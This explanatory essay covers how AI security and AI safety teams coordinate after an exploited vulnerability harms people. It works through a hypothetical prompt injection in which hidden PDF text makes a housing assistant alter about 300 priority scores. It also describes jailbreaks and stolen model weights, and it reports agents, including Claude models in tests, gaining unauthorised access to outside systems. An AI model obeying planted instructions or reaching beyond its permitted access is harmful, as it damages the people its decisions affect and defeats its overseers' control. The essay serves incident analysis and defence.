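# How AI security and AI safety teams coordinate when an exploited vulnerability harms people, society or the environment

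## What AI security teams and AI safety teams do

AI security means protecting AI systems against unauthorised access, tampering and disruption, and responding to intrusions. AI safety means assessing and preventing harm from an AI system's behaviour, whether or not anyone attacked it. Companies that build or run AI often give these jobs to different teams under different managers. This arrangement works less well when someone exploits a weakness in an AI system and harms people outside the company, because each team can then explain only part of what happened.

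Suppose a city housing office uses an AI assistant to read applications for emergency accommodation and give each one a priority score. Someone uploads a PDF with white text on a white page, instructing the assistant to raise that application's score and lower the others. The assistant rereads the file every night and changes about 300 scores over nine nights before an administrator notices.

The security team can work out how the attacker got in from the file, the upload time, the account and the list of altered records. By evening, it can remove the file and take away the assistant's permission to change scores. This evidence doesn't show who slept in a car because of a wrong score, whether caseworkers had overruled the assistant in the worst cases, or which families are still waiting behind people they should be ahead of. To find that out, someone has to know how the office uses the scores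 and which applicants a delay would harm most.

### The terms

Security teams classify damage by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for information security, Congress defined confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability as ensuring timely and reliable access. Integrity applies to a system's behaviour as well as its data, and the housing office case was a loss of integrity.

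*Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), a paper by five engineers at the software company Red Hat, defines an AI security vulnerability as a flaw in an AI system, resulting from an exploitable weakness, that damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. An exploit is whatever makes use of the flaw. Here the exploit is the hidden line of text. The vulnerability is that the assistant cannot reliably tell an applicant's document from an instruction and has permission to act on the mistake.

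The word "system" in that definition is deliberate. A model is software trained on data to make predictions or decisions, and an AI system is the model plus the software that runs it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues give the example of a model that produces unsafe images for some prompts, inside an application that never uses it to generate images. The model is flawed, but the flaw is not a vulnerability in that system. They apply the distinction inconsistently. They count supporting libraries as part of an AI system, yet exclude flaws in those libraries from AI vulnerabilities because the existing public register of software flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), already covers them. Including those flaws works better for judging harm. Red Hat, in a later post on AI security and safety, points out that servers, interfaces and orchestration software often make up most of an AI system.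 At the housing office, an ordinary database permission caused the damage.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues define a hazard as unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". This can happen without an attacker. If the assistant had learned from old case files to mark down applicants who write poor English, the same families might have lost the same places, and the security team would have had no intruder to look for. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines a hazard differently, as a potentially harmful event rather than a way in which a model behaves.

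Definitions of "incident" also differ. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a general guide to handling intrusions from the US standards institute NIST, includes an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" one of the three security properties. The OECD requires actual harm, such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or damage to the environment. The theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) is therefore immediately an incident for NIST but perhaps never one for the OECD, while the assistant that marks down poor English could be an incident for the OECD but not for NIST. Both teams can use "incident" to mean an event that has happened and that an organisation must investigate, as opposed to a weakness that someone might use. External harm is the part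 of the damage that reaches people, social institutions or the environment, rather than the AI system or its owner.

### The security team

Before an incident, an AI security team controls who can access models and data, tests the defences, fixes flaws and monitors for intrusion. When something goes wrong, the team's incident handlers take over. According to Nelson and colleagues, they verify that an incident has occurred, collect and analyse evidence, set priorities, limit the damage, find the root cause and restore operations. Limiting the damage includes containment, such as revoking access or switching a model off.

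AI security teams' skills come mostly from ordinary computer security: cryptography, networks, identity and access management, and vulnerability management. AI adds adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers manipulate models through their inputs or training data. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, describe the security problem as involving a valuable asset, an adversary who means harm, and a vulnerability the adversary can use. They use the example of a message sent between two people to show why accidents and attacks require different tools. If noise on the line corrupts the message, a checksum, a short number computed from the text, lets the recipient notice. But an attacker can alter the text and recompute the checksum, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Security training prepares people for opponents who adapt, but it doesn't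 by itself teach them to judge how a wrong housing decision affects a family.

The security team often works under a chief information security officer and follows established procedures, which contain little about AI safety. Nelson and colleagues list leadership, technology staff, lawyers, press officers, human resources, physical security and the owners of the affected assets as having a role in an incident, but they don't list a safety team. Their list only gives examples and is meant for organisations of every sort, so it is weak evidence about AI companies. Still, a security team that copied it would have nobody to call whose job is to assess external harm. The closest role on the list is the asset owner, who has a view on what to restore first.

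### Three jobs called "safety"

There may be no single AI safety team for the security team to contact. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, observe that researchers, policymakers and practitioners define both AI security and AI safety inconsistently. They define AI safety broadly, saying that systems should behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values. Their working list has 25 categories of harmful content and safety. A list built around content suits a chatbot better than the housing office, where the assistant wrote nothing offensive and only changed numbers.

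In practice, "safety" covers at least three jobs. One is preventing product harm, meaning injury or unfairness caused by a product in normal use. Red Hat's examples are discriminatory answers, invented facts and unsafe medical advice, and it recommends repeated testing to measure how likely harmful outputs are. Lin and colleagues mention a medical AI that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of embedded biases. The work needs someone who knows the field where the product is used, such as medicine or housing, and people who can test a model statistically. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would also involve ethicists, policymakers and the public. At the housing office, the person with the most relevant knowledge probably works for the city, and the developer of the underlying model may not know that person exists.

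Trust and safety is a separate field that grew up at social media companies and deals with abusive users and harmful content. Sidhpurwala and colleagues write that these teams have the interdisciplinary skills the security community has historically lacked. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one such team at an AI developer, with specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The team writes the rules of use, runs classifiers (models that flag prohibited activity in real time), steers or stops responses, and warns users or closes accounts. It also considers harm along five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. Anthropic calls this a lens and not a formal grading system, so it doesn't give investigators a severity score.

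Some safety work looks much like security work. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its investigators detect suspicious activity, study the methods, attribute it where they can and ban the accounts. But the person they are investigating may be a paying customer who hasn't broken into any system and is using the model against someone else.

Alignment researchers study why a model itself acts harmfully, and some of them work on catastrophic risks from more capable systems. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap describes the aim as ensuring that models "do not autonomously cause harm". The company applied this expertise in July 2026, after it found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the events to a failure of operational security and to two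 alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Staff hardened the isolated test environments and added monitoring that can block an action. To investigate the alignment issues, they re-ran models with small changes to the test environment and inspected the models' internal states. None of this work establishes who or what an incident affected, how badly, or whether the harm continues, which is the task of a separate harm assessment.

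Companies also divide these jobs differently, and the divisions change. Sidhpurwala and colleagues note that trust and safety teams are often aligned with security but managed separately, so their work may be left out of the company's overall risk management. Anthropic lists Security, Safeguards and Alignment as separate areas in its roadmap, and expects many of its goals to require coordination "across reporting lines". The Next Web, citing Wired, reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's safety teams now report to a new vice president of research and safety. In a statement that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, chief research officer Mark Chen explained that he wanted safety work integrated with model development and involved earlier in launch decisions. That may help before a launch, but it doesn't settle whom an incident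 handler should call after hours, and the right contact has changed more than once. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, that team is the third safety structure the company has taken apart.

Which of these people an incident needs depends on what happened, so an instruction to "tell the safety team" is incomplete unless it specifies whom to tell. The housing case needs product-harm experts first, and perhaps no alignment researcher, since the assistant did what the hidden text told it to. If a thief uses stolen credentials to run a fraud campaign through a model, trust and safety staff are needed to trace the misuse and look for its targets. If a model breaks out of a test with no attacker involved, the incident needs alignment researchers, and if the model also reaches a hospital's computers, it needs someone who understands hospitals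 as well.

### The 2024 call for exchange

After listing ways an AI system can lose confidentiality, integrity or availability, *Building Trust* explicitly states that AI security and AI safety teams must exchange information to explore the full impact of an exploited vulnerability, so that someone can add safeguards against a repeat. The paper argues that a loss of confidentiality or integrity may lead to human, social or environmental harm, and that this harm "may only be ascertained in the context of the model's operational use", meaning its task, tools, permissions and users, the people it affects and the checks around it.

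The passage leaves out availability, apparently because the paper classes most denial-of-service attacks as software issues rather than AI model issues. Yet an outage could harm an applicant who can't reach the housing office's assistant on a freezing night. The passage's stated purpose is to prevent future incidents, but the families in the queue need someone to correct their scores now. Red Hat's blog adaptation of the paper keeps the distinction between security and safety but omits the call for exchange.

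The paper uses "environmental" harm to cover two different things. One is damage that follows when an AI system loses confidentiality or integrity. The paper gives no example, but Nelson and colleagues describe an intruder who steals credentials and uses them to make industrial control systems shut down or destroy physical components. If an AI system ran the valves at a sewage works, the same sort of intrusion could pollute a river. The other, mentioned in a footnote, is the ecological impact of developing and using AI, which the paper counts as part of AI safety because its effects accumulate. The security and safety teams' exchange concerns only the first kind, because AI's ordinary electricity use involves no exploited vulnerability and leaves incident handlers nothing to contain.

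The paper also expects security and safety to work at different speeds. It treats vulnerabilities as static, because they are present in the code or model from the start, and says they need a rapid response once someone finds them. It treats hazards as dynamic, because society's view of what is harmful shifts and a hazard may surface years after release. This distinction is reasonable for a biased model but fits an exploited vulnerability badly, since the harm can begin within minutes of the attack and the safety team then has to work at the security team's pace.

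They leave open how the exchange should happen. Most of their detailed proposals deal with outsiders who report hazards to a model's maker, and include a public numbering scheme and a panel for contested reports. Within an organisation, they recommend parallel structures with areas of collaboration. They come closest to a mechanism when they suggest that security and safety report forms may need to combine their fields so that staff can assign each report to an AI safety team or an AI security team, although the housing case belongs with both.

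So an organisation that accepts the argument still has to choose a channel, such as a shared ticket, a standing meeting or a named person on call. It also has to define an escalation trigger, a rule set in advance for passing an incident to another team or a higher authority. The trigger can't be proof of external harm if only the safety team can establish that. The organisation must also decide what to share, because a complete attack log may be useless to a housing specialist and dangerous in the wrong hands, while a one-line summary may leave out the 300 names. The paper doesn't make anyone responsible for the exchange, so a security team that removed the PDF, closed its ticket and told nobody would break none of the paper's rules.

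## Which events concern both teams

Before a company can put someone in charge of the exchange between the teams, it has to decide which events call for one. Most don't, such as a chatbot recommending a restaurant that has closed, because there is no intrusion to investigate. The housing office needed both teams, but only someone who already knew about the hidden text could be sure of that. A usable test has to work for the administrator who noticed the altered scores and couldn't tell whether the cause was an attack, a software bug or something odd the model had learned.

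### Three ways to draw the line

Lin and colleagues use malicious intent to distinguish AI security from AI safety. They define AI safety as a system's avoidance of unintended harm, and AI security as its resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Under these definitions, it is a safety failure when a chatbot gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data, and a security failure when it writes malicious code because someone tricked it past its filters.

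This definition doesn't clearly fit one of their own examples, in which an attacker hijacks a self-driving car and it crashes. They call the hijacking a security breach and the crash a safety failure, but the attacker may well have wanted the crash. The harm is "unintended" only from the point of view of the people who built the car, and from that point of view almost every attack that hurts somebody is also a safety failure. So intent helps explain what caused an event, but it doesn't determine who has to deal with it.

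*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety means preventing harm that a system might inflict on the outside world, and security means protecting the system from malicious outsiders. The paper describes a causal chain in which an attacker compromises some property of the system, the system may then behave abnormally, and that behaviour may damage its surroundings. The chain starts with a security failure and ends in a safety harm. The housing office example fits this chain well, since the hidden text corrupted the assistant and families lost their places as a result.

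Qi and colleagues also give a reason for both teams to judge whether an event will recur. Safety specialists can often estimate the frequency of accidents from past data, but a fault that occurs by accident once in a million uses can occur every time if an attacker controls what triggers it. The weak point in their boundary is the word "malicious", which makes it depend on intent again. They acknowledge a grey area in which people feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and cite the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example.

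*When it comes to AI incidents*, an OECD blog post that does not represent the organisation's views, treats security as the part of safety that deals with malicious actors. It gives the example of a camera that fails to recognise people with certain facial features, which harms those people without any attacker being involved. If burglars learn to alter their features so that a home security camera misses them, the risk also depends on how easy the trick is and how many people know it.

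They also claim that all security incidents are harm events, though not all harm events are security incidents. The second half is right, but the first is wrong when a security team stops an intrusion before it causes harm. If it were true, the test would be simple, because the security team would call the safety team every time. Suppose someone steals a housing office caseworker's password, logs in, and loses access ten minutes later, before opening a file or changing a score. The intrusion is a security incident under NIST's definition, but nobody outside has suffered anything, so under the OECD's own definitions it is at most a hazard.

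The claim could hold if "harm" included damage to the system's owner, but then it wouldn't help determine whether the safety team has any work to do. It could also hold if near misses counted. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, does count them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) quotes its definition as including any "alleged harm or near harm event". There is no general agreement on whether near misses should count, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the definition of an incident affects what organisations monitor and investigate. A safety team that records only actual harm would never hear about the two o'clock login, so it couldn't learn from it before a faster intruder arrived.

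### Exploits and harm

An exploited vulnerability and external harm can each occur without the other. The OECD post lists six real cases, three accidental and three caused by attackers. The following table shows these cases and the caught intrusion.

| | External harm | No external harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploited vulnerability** | Face-swapping fraud; anti-Semitic search results; AIXBT trading agent, if its investors lost money | Housing office login caught in time; AIXBT, if only its operator lost money |
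| **No exploited vulnerability** | Misread number plate; Character.ai chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide | Alexa's suggestion of a dangerous TikTok challenge to a ten-year-old, if she ignored it |

The face-swapping fraud took place in Nanjing, where a man bought 1.95 million personal records and used AI software to get past a payment platform's facial recognition. *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that he got into 23 people's accounts and stole 15,996 yuan, or roughly $2,200. Even in this case, it takes some work to identify who was harmed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1163* lists the 23 account holders, the platform, and everyone whose records he had bought, though this last group had lost their privacy before he used any AI. The case also involved two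 AI systems. The platform had an intrusion, while the maker of the face-swapping software may have had no breach, only a user committing fraud with it.

AIXBT, an automated commentator on cryptocurrency markets that also had a wallet, is harder to classify. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* records that in March 2025 an intruder reportedly got into its dashboard and queued two fraudulent prompts, after which the agent sent away 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200. The database lists users and investors among those harmed. But The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* describes the wallet as one for building model portfolios, so the direct loss may have fallen on the operator. The OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) also lists market disruption as a harm. To classify the case, someone has to find out what happened to the investors, which the dashboard's access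 log won't show.

The cause was also disputed at first. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports that the agent's own account posted that it had "got baited" into sending the money and that the loss was only 30 ether. The maintainer replied that someone had broken into the dashboard and that nobody had tricked the agent. Both explanations involve an exploited vulnerability, but they require different repairs.

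A bus lane camera in Bath photographed a woman whose T-shirt bore the word "knitter", and the system read it as a registration number. *Couple fined after bus lane camera photographs text on woman's top* (Shah, 2021) reports that the council then fined a couple from Surrey £90, although they hadn't been near the city. (The AI Incident Database's *Incident 171* says, apparently by mistake, that the council fined the woman in the shirt.) No attacker was involved, but someone could deliberately print a stranger's number on a shirt, and the stranger would be fined too.

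The Google Images results are a borderline case. Searches for "Jewish baby strollers" returned anti-Semitic pictures, allegedly because of a hate speech campaign. Such a campaign needs no break-in, since people can publish captioned pictures and wait for the search engine to index them. The case belongs in the top row only if a ranking that outsiders can manipulate counts as a vulnerability. It does if altered behaviour counts as a loss of integrity, as in the housing office case.

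So the table is useful for sorting cases after an investigation. On the first evening of an incident, the security team may not yet know which row a case belongs in, and the safety team may not know which column.

### Four hard cases

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model reads, as the attacker did at the housing office. Suppose someone hides instructions in a product review and a shop's assistant starts insulting customers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues use prompt injection to show how the line between security and safety blurs, because what people usually treat as a security attack can produce toxic content. Under all three boundaries, the attack is a matter for security and the insults can be a matter for safety. The security team has to remove the review and stop the assistant from following instructions hidden in other reviews, while the safety team has to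 find out who received the abuse and how bad it was.

The boundaries begin to diverge if the attacker is a bored fourteen-year-old acting out of curiosity, because intent is then hard to establish. The customers have still read the same insults, and both teams have the same work to do. A customer's screenshot wouldn't show whether there had been an injection, because a badly trained assistant can be abusive without one.

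A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for building a bomb. The user types the prompt while logged in to their own account, so nobody has entered a system without permission. Qi and colleagues still consider this a security failure, whether or not the output is useful, because the guardrail it breaks is a critical property of the system. They are replying to critics who argue that such instructions are too naive and impractical to pose a real danger. Qi and colleagues accept that the harm was moderate in 2024, but they expect it to grow as models become more powerful and want defenders to get practice now.

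Sidhpurwala and colleagues give a narrower reason for treating a jailbreak as a security matter. They count it as a loss of confidentiality when a model reveals information that could cause widespread damage and isn't generally available. A bomb recipe copied from a public website would not count. Applying this test requires safety expertise, because someone has to judge how dangerous the information is and how easily a person could find it elsewhere. A jailbreak that only produces a rude poem can stay with whoever maintains the guardrail.

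Many companies haven't decided where such reports should go. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of disclosure policies at 264 AI vendors, found that 36% of the vendors had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security in their disclosure documents. Someone who discovers a serious jailbreak may therefore have trouble reaching either team.

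If an intruder copies a model's weights and nothing else happens for months, the theft seems to concern only the security team, because an attacker caused it and so far it has harmed only the developer.

Yet the safety team urgently needs to work out what the model could help the thief do, and whom to warn. A thief who runs the model on their own computers doesn't have to get past the developer's classifiers, has no account for the developer to close, and holds a copy the developer can't find or revoke. If the thief uses that copy for fraud months later, the victims will have no reason to connect the fraud with the break-in. A test that counts only events that have already caused harm would bring in the safety team after the best time to act.

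In the last case, a developer's own model exploits another company's systems with no human attacker. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that draws on 23 experts, cites recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In the case considered here, nobody told the model to do this or wanted it to.

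A test based on human intent would wrongly class this as an accident and leave it to the safety team alone. Lin and colleagues give hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders as examples of the adversary, and nobody like that is involved here. But the other company still has an intruder on its servers, so its security team has to close the hole, revoke credentials and check what the intruder read, just as it would if a person had broken in. The developer's security team also has work to do, because the model got out of an environment that should have held it.

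The intent test would still be impractical if the model itself counted as the adversary. It would no longer test human intent, and its answer would depend on whether a model can mean harm, which the teams can't settle on the night of the incident. Even finding out why the model acted as it did may take weeks of experiments, and the teams need to decide who joins the investigation before then. The OECD post's boundary has the same problem because it relies on malicious actors. Direction of harm works better if its definition doesn't require a malicious outsider, since the harm went from the developer's system into the other company's. Used alone, though, it would still classify the incident as a safety problem for the developer and overlook the failed containment.

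Pustozerova and colleagues explain why the cause of an incident involving AI agents can stay unclear even when there is an attacker. When one agent passes a task to another, the fault may lie with the person who started the task, the data, a malicious tool, or a communication failure between agents. The vulnerability may also arise only from how the components interact, even though each works as expected. A compromised agent may even alter the logs that investigators would use to find the cause.

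### A test that doesn't depend on the cause

A better test is based on an incident's effects. An incident involving an AI system concerns both teams until at least one of two effects has been ruled out. The first is a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in any system, including another company's. The second is harm to people, institutions or the environment, including harm that could plausibly follow later. The security team is best placed to rule out the loss, and the safety team to rule out the harm. Each team can leave once it has done so.

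The housing administrator can use this test without knowing about the PDF. She needs both teams because nobody can explain 300 of the scores and families may have lost their places. The two o'clock login concerns both teams until someone confirms from the logs that the intruder changed nothing and read nobody's file. The security team can then finish alone. The number plate concerns both teams until somebody looks at the photograph. The safety team stays involved when weights are stolen, because the loss is certain and nobody can rule out later harm. The model that breaks into another company's servers concerns both teams as soon as anyone notices, whatever it was trying to do.

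The test produces false alarms because it counts "we don't know yet" as a reason to call. Suppose a company investigates 200 incidents a month, of which 10 really need both teams, and the test brings in both teams for those 10 and 50 others. If one person can rule out each false alarm in half an hour, they take 25 hours a month. If each takes a full eight-hour day, they take 400 hours, and people will start dismissing incidents without checking them. These numbers are invented, and a company would have to measure its own. Pustozerova and colleagues similarly warn that too much administrative work on incident reports can cause failures of its own.

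Other industries accept some of this burden. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and that banking rules use near-miss data to manage risk. But a popular chatbot can give thousands of wrong answers in a morning, and no company could have two teams investigate each one. The test therefore has to cover only incidents that someone is already investigating. This keeps the number of calls down, but it misses incidents that nobody investigates. If the administrator had blamed the odd scores on a busy week, neither team would have heard about them.

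## Why harm depends on where the model is used

Once both teams have joined an investigation, someone has to judge how serious the incident is. The security team may already have a severity score for the vulnerability, and it would save time if that score also showed how much harm to expect outside the company. Sidhpurwala and colleagues think it can't, because external harm "may only be ascertained in the context of the model's operational use". They don't spell out the argument for this, but it seems to run as follows:

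1. The same flaw has different effects in different deployments.
2. These effects depend on facts about use that a technical description of the flaw doesn't contain.
3. So nobody can settle how severe the harm is from the flaw alone.

Their example of a flawed image model in an application that never uses it to make images supports the first premise. If another company puts the same model behind a children's drawing app, the flaw becomes urgent. This is an easy case because nobody can reach the flaw in the first application. The premise also has to hold when an attacker succeeds in both applications. Qi and colleagues allow for this, since a compromise in their causal chain doesn't have to end in damage.

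The second premise is about what a vulnerability report contains, which is typically how an attacker gets in, what they can change and which versions have the flaw. At the housing office, the report would have covered the hidden text but not how long a family waits after losing its place. Sidhpurwala and colleagues add that the impact of a hazard varies greatly between groups with different cultures and social systems. Even someone who knows exactly what the software is used for may therefore misjudge the harm if they don't know who is affected.

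To show how severe a vulnerability is, a report's author needs to know where the model is used. A report that read "hidden text can reorder the city's queue for emergency beds" would make the severity fairly obvious, but its author would have to know about the queue to write it.

The conclusion is weaker than the sentence by Sidhpurwala and colleagues that it is meant to support. It implies that people can't judge harm from the flaw alone, but they may still be able to learn something useful about the harm before they know how anyone uses the model. By writing "only", Sidhpurwala and colleagues seem to rule that out.

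### How vulnerability scores handle context

Security teams already have a method that considers both a flaw and the setting in which the software is used. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) specifies CVSS, which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports incident response teams, groups the ratings partly by who has the information to fill them in.

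Base metrics describe what stays the same wherever the software runs, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over the internet, whether they need to log in, and how much confidentiality, integrity or availability the system loses. The supplier usually fills these in. The organisation that runs the software sets the environmental metrics. It can record how much it depends on each of the three security properties and replace base values that don't fit, for instance if the system is on an isolated network. Threat metrics record whether attackers are already using the flaw.

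FIRST writes that environmental information is available only to the end consumer, which is close to the second premise of Red Hat's argument. If the consumer leaves these metrics blank, the calculation assumes the worst case, in which the organisation depends heavily on all three properties.

The environmental metrics also include a way to represent injury. CVSS separates the vulnerable system from "subsequent systems", meaning whatever else the exploit affects, and people can count among these. For the effect on a subsequent system's integrity or availability, the consumer can choose a special value called Safety, which ranks above High. It applies when an exploit could predictably cause at least a major injury to one person. FIRST takes its injury categories from IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard:

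| Category | Consequence | Safety value applies? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at worst | No |
| Marginal | Major injuries to one or more people | Yes |
| Critical | Loss of a single life | Yes |
| Catastrophic | Multiple loss of life | Yes |

A flaw that could seriously injure one person gets the same Safety value as a flaw that could kill a hundred. The value also covers only harm to people. It doesn't apply if an attacker releases sewage into a river and kills large numbers of fish but hurts nobody.

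Suppliers can't use the Safety value in a base score. *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4*, a page from CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, divides the effect on subsequent systems into three levels. Only the Safety value reaches the top level, so a supplier's base score can't go above the middle one. When a customer leaves the environmental metrics blank, the score therefore includes a cautious default for the customer's data but not the possibility that someone could get hurt.

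Suppliers have a supplemental metric, also called Safety, for products whose intended use affects safety, such as an insulin pump. They can mark it "Present" to warn that the flaw could cause at least a major injury, but this never changes the score. FIRST lets each customer decide how much weight to give supplemental information. This makes sense because the pump's manufacturer knows that the pump can injure someone but may not know whether a particular hospital still uses it. However, anyone who sorts vulnerabilities by score alone will miss the warning. The metric is also optional, and FIRST cautions that a missing value doesn't mean there is no danger.

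### One flaw in three deployments

Suppose a developer sells the same assistant to a film website, a hospital and a welfare office, and an outsider can alter the documents it looks up before answering. The film website's assistant recommends films. The hospital's assistant reads drug guidelines and suggests doses. The welfare office's assistant checks applications against eligibility rules, and its refusals take effect unless the applicant appeals.

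All three customers receive the same base rating, which CVSS writes as a string of abbreviations called a vector:

`CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P/VC:N/VI:H/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`

The first part means the attacker can attack over a network (AV:N), has no special defences or conditions to overcome (AC:L, AT:N) and needs no account (PR:N). "UI:P" means a user has to do something ordinary, in this case ask a question that makes the assistant fetch an altered document. The attack severely damages the assistant's integrity (VI:H) but reveals no secrets (VC:N) and causes no outage (VA:N). The last three values mean the supplier has recorded no effect on any other system.

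The result is 7.1, which is based on expert judgments of severity, not on measured harm. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of values into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups' severity, and fitted the ranking to the 0-to-10 scale. This vector's group has a top score of 7.2 in the lookup table in Debian's *constants4.py*, part of an open-source CVSS calculator. The calculator subtracts a little from that score because the vector isn't the worst in its group.

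Here the worst vector would also include some loss of confidentiality and a total loss of availability, which puts it three steps above this one on a scale of eight. The next group down on that scale scores 5.7, which is 1.5 points below 7.2. The calculation in Debian's *cvss4.py* multiplies 3/8 by 1.5 to get 0.5625. It then averages this with zeros for the three other scales that have a lower group, which gives about 0.14. Subtracting this from 7.2 gives 7.06, which rounds to 7.1.

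Each customer can now add its own values to the vector:

| Deployment | Values added | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| Film recommender | `/IR:L` | 5.7 (Medium) |
| Hospital medication assistant | `/IR:H/MSI:S` | 9.2 (Critical) |
| Welfare eligibility screener | `/IR:H` | 7.1 (High) |
| Welfare screener that also corrupts a payments database | `/IR:H/MSI:H` | 8.3 (High) |

The integrity requirement (IR) is how much damage the organisation expects if it can't trust the assistant's answers. The film site sets it to Low because a bad recommendation wastes a viewer's evening. The hospital sets it to High and adds the Safety value (MSI:S) because a wrong dose can kill a patient. The supplier's score of 7.1 was therefore 1.4 points too high for the film site and 2.1 points too low for the hospital.

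A single fact about the hospital, one that wouldn't be in the developer's description of the flaw, can account for all of those 2.1 points. If a pharmacist reliably checks every suggested dose before a nurse gives it, serious injury may no longer be predictable. Without the Safety value, the score falls back to 7.1.

The welfare office also sets its integrity requirement to High, since wrong answers could be catastrophic for applicants. This doesn't change the score, because the calculation had already assumed High. The office can raise the score to 8.3 if the assistant passes its decisions to a separate payments database and seriously corrupts that database. But the increase reflects damage to the database, and applicants may be just as badly off if a clerk copies the wrong decisions into it by hand.

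CERT/CC also maintains Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method that produces a decision about when to act rather than a score. An organisation that runs the software considers whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how exposed its system is, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and a factor called "human impact". Based on these, the organisation defers the fix, schedules it, brings it forward or carries it out immediately.

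In SSVC, human impact combines mission impact and safety impact. Mission impact is the effect on the functions the organisation exists to perform, ranging from slight degradation to failure of the whole mission. Safety impact includes the injury categories from IEC 61508 as well as environmental damage, financial loss and psychological harm, so SSVC covers a polluted river, which CVSS's Safety value leaves out.

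| Deployment | Mission impact | Safety impact | Human impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommender | Minor degradation | Negligible | Low |
| Hospital medication assistant | Staff can fall back on printed guidelines | Critical, if one patient could die | High |
| Welfare eligibility screener | An essential function fails | Negligible, unless losses bankrupt people | Medium |

Each deadline depends on these ratings and on the answers about exploitation, exposure and automation. If those answers are the same for all three places, SSVC would give the hospital a deadline at least as urgent as the film site's. Both methods put the hospital first, the welfare office second and the film site last.

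### Harms that the scores leave out

That order doesn't account for what happened at the welfare office. Suppose the altered document makes the assistant refuse 1,200 people, who each lose £400 a month, or £480,000 a month in total. If the assistant had refused only three people, the CVSS score would still be 7.1. FIRST states that the number of customers affected and the money lost are outside the scope of CVSS, and tells organisations to consider them separately.

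SSVC considers financial loss, but its categories are coarse. Losses that several people can't easily absorb are rated Negligible, and the rating rises to Marginal only when several people are likely to go bankrupt. Tenants who are evicted after missing two months' rent may never go bankrupt, so their losses could be rated Negligible.

Neither method records unfairness. An attacker could change the document so that the assistant refuses applicants at random, or so that it refuses only those with foreign-sounding names. The second attack also wrongs people by discriminating against them, and may break additional laws, but both attacks can have the same vector and SSVC ratings. The methods also don't record whether someone missed a deadline to appeal, which may turn a temporary mistake into a permanent loss of rights, or whether people heard about the refusals and stopped applying.

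CVSS's supplemental Recovery metric describes how a system's services recover after an attack, so it could mislead someone looking for lasting harm. The welfare office might restore the original document and have the assistant working properly within an hour, while the evicted tenant has to stay with a friend all winter.

An analyst who knew more about the applicants might also choose different CVSS values. If eligibility for benefits determines whether someone can get insulin, a wrong refusal could predictably cause serious injury. The welfare office could then justify choosing the Safety value, which would raise its score from 7.1 to 9.2, the same as the hospital's. The security team is unlikely to know about this link, but a benefits specialist probably would.

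CVSS is meant to compare how severe software vulnerabilities are, and these gaps don't make it unsuitable for that. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US government's vulnerability database, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". A low score therefore doesn't establish that nobody was seriously harmed.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument about context in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 post in the AI Snake Oil newsletter. They argue that a safety question is meaningful only when it specifies a context, and they dispute the common assumption that safety is a property of the model itself. They compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

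Their argument is strongest for misuse, because the person misusing a model decides what information it gets. Someone who wants to defraud a company can ask for a polite email about an overdue invoice. An honest bookkeeper might make exactly the same request, and the model has no information about who will send the email or whether the invoice exists.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that work on the model alone has limited effect. They apply this conclusion to red teaming, in which companies attack their own models before release to find weaknesses, and to researchers' attempts to make alignment training harder to break. They also apply it to proposals to restrict open models and policymakers' search for an amount of training computation above which a model is risky enough to regulate.

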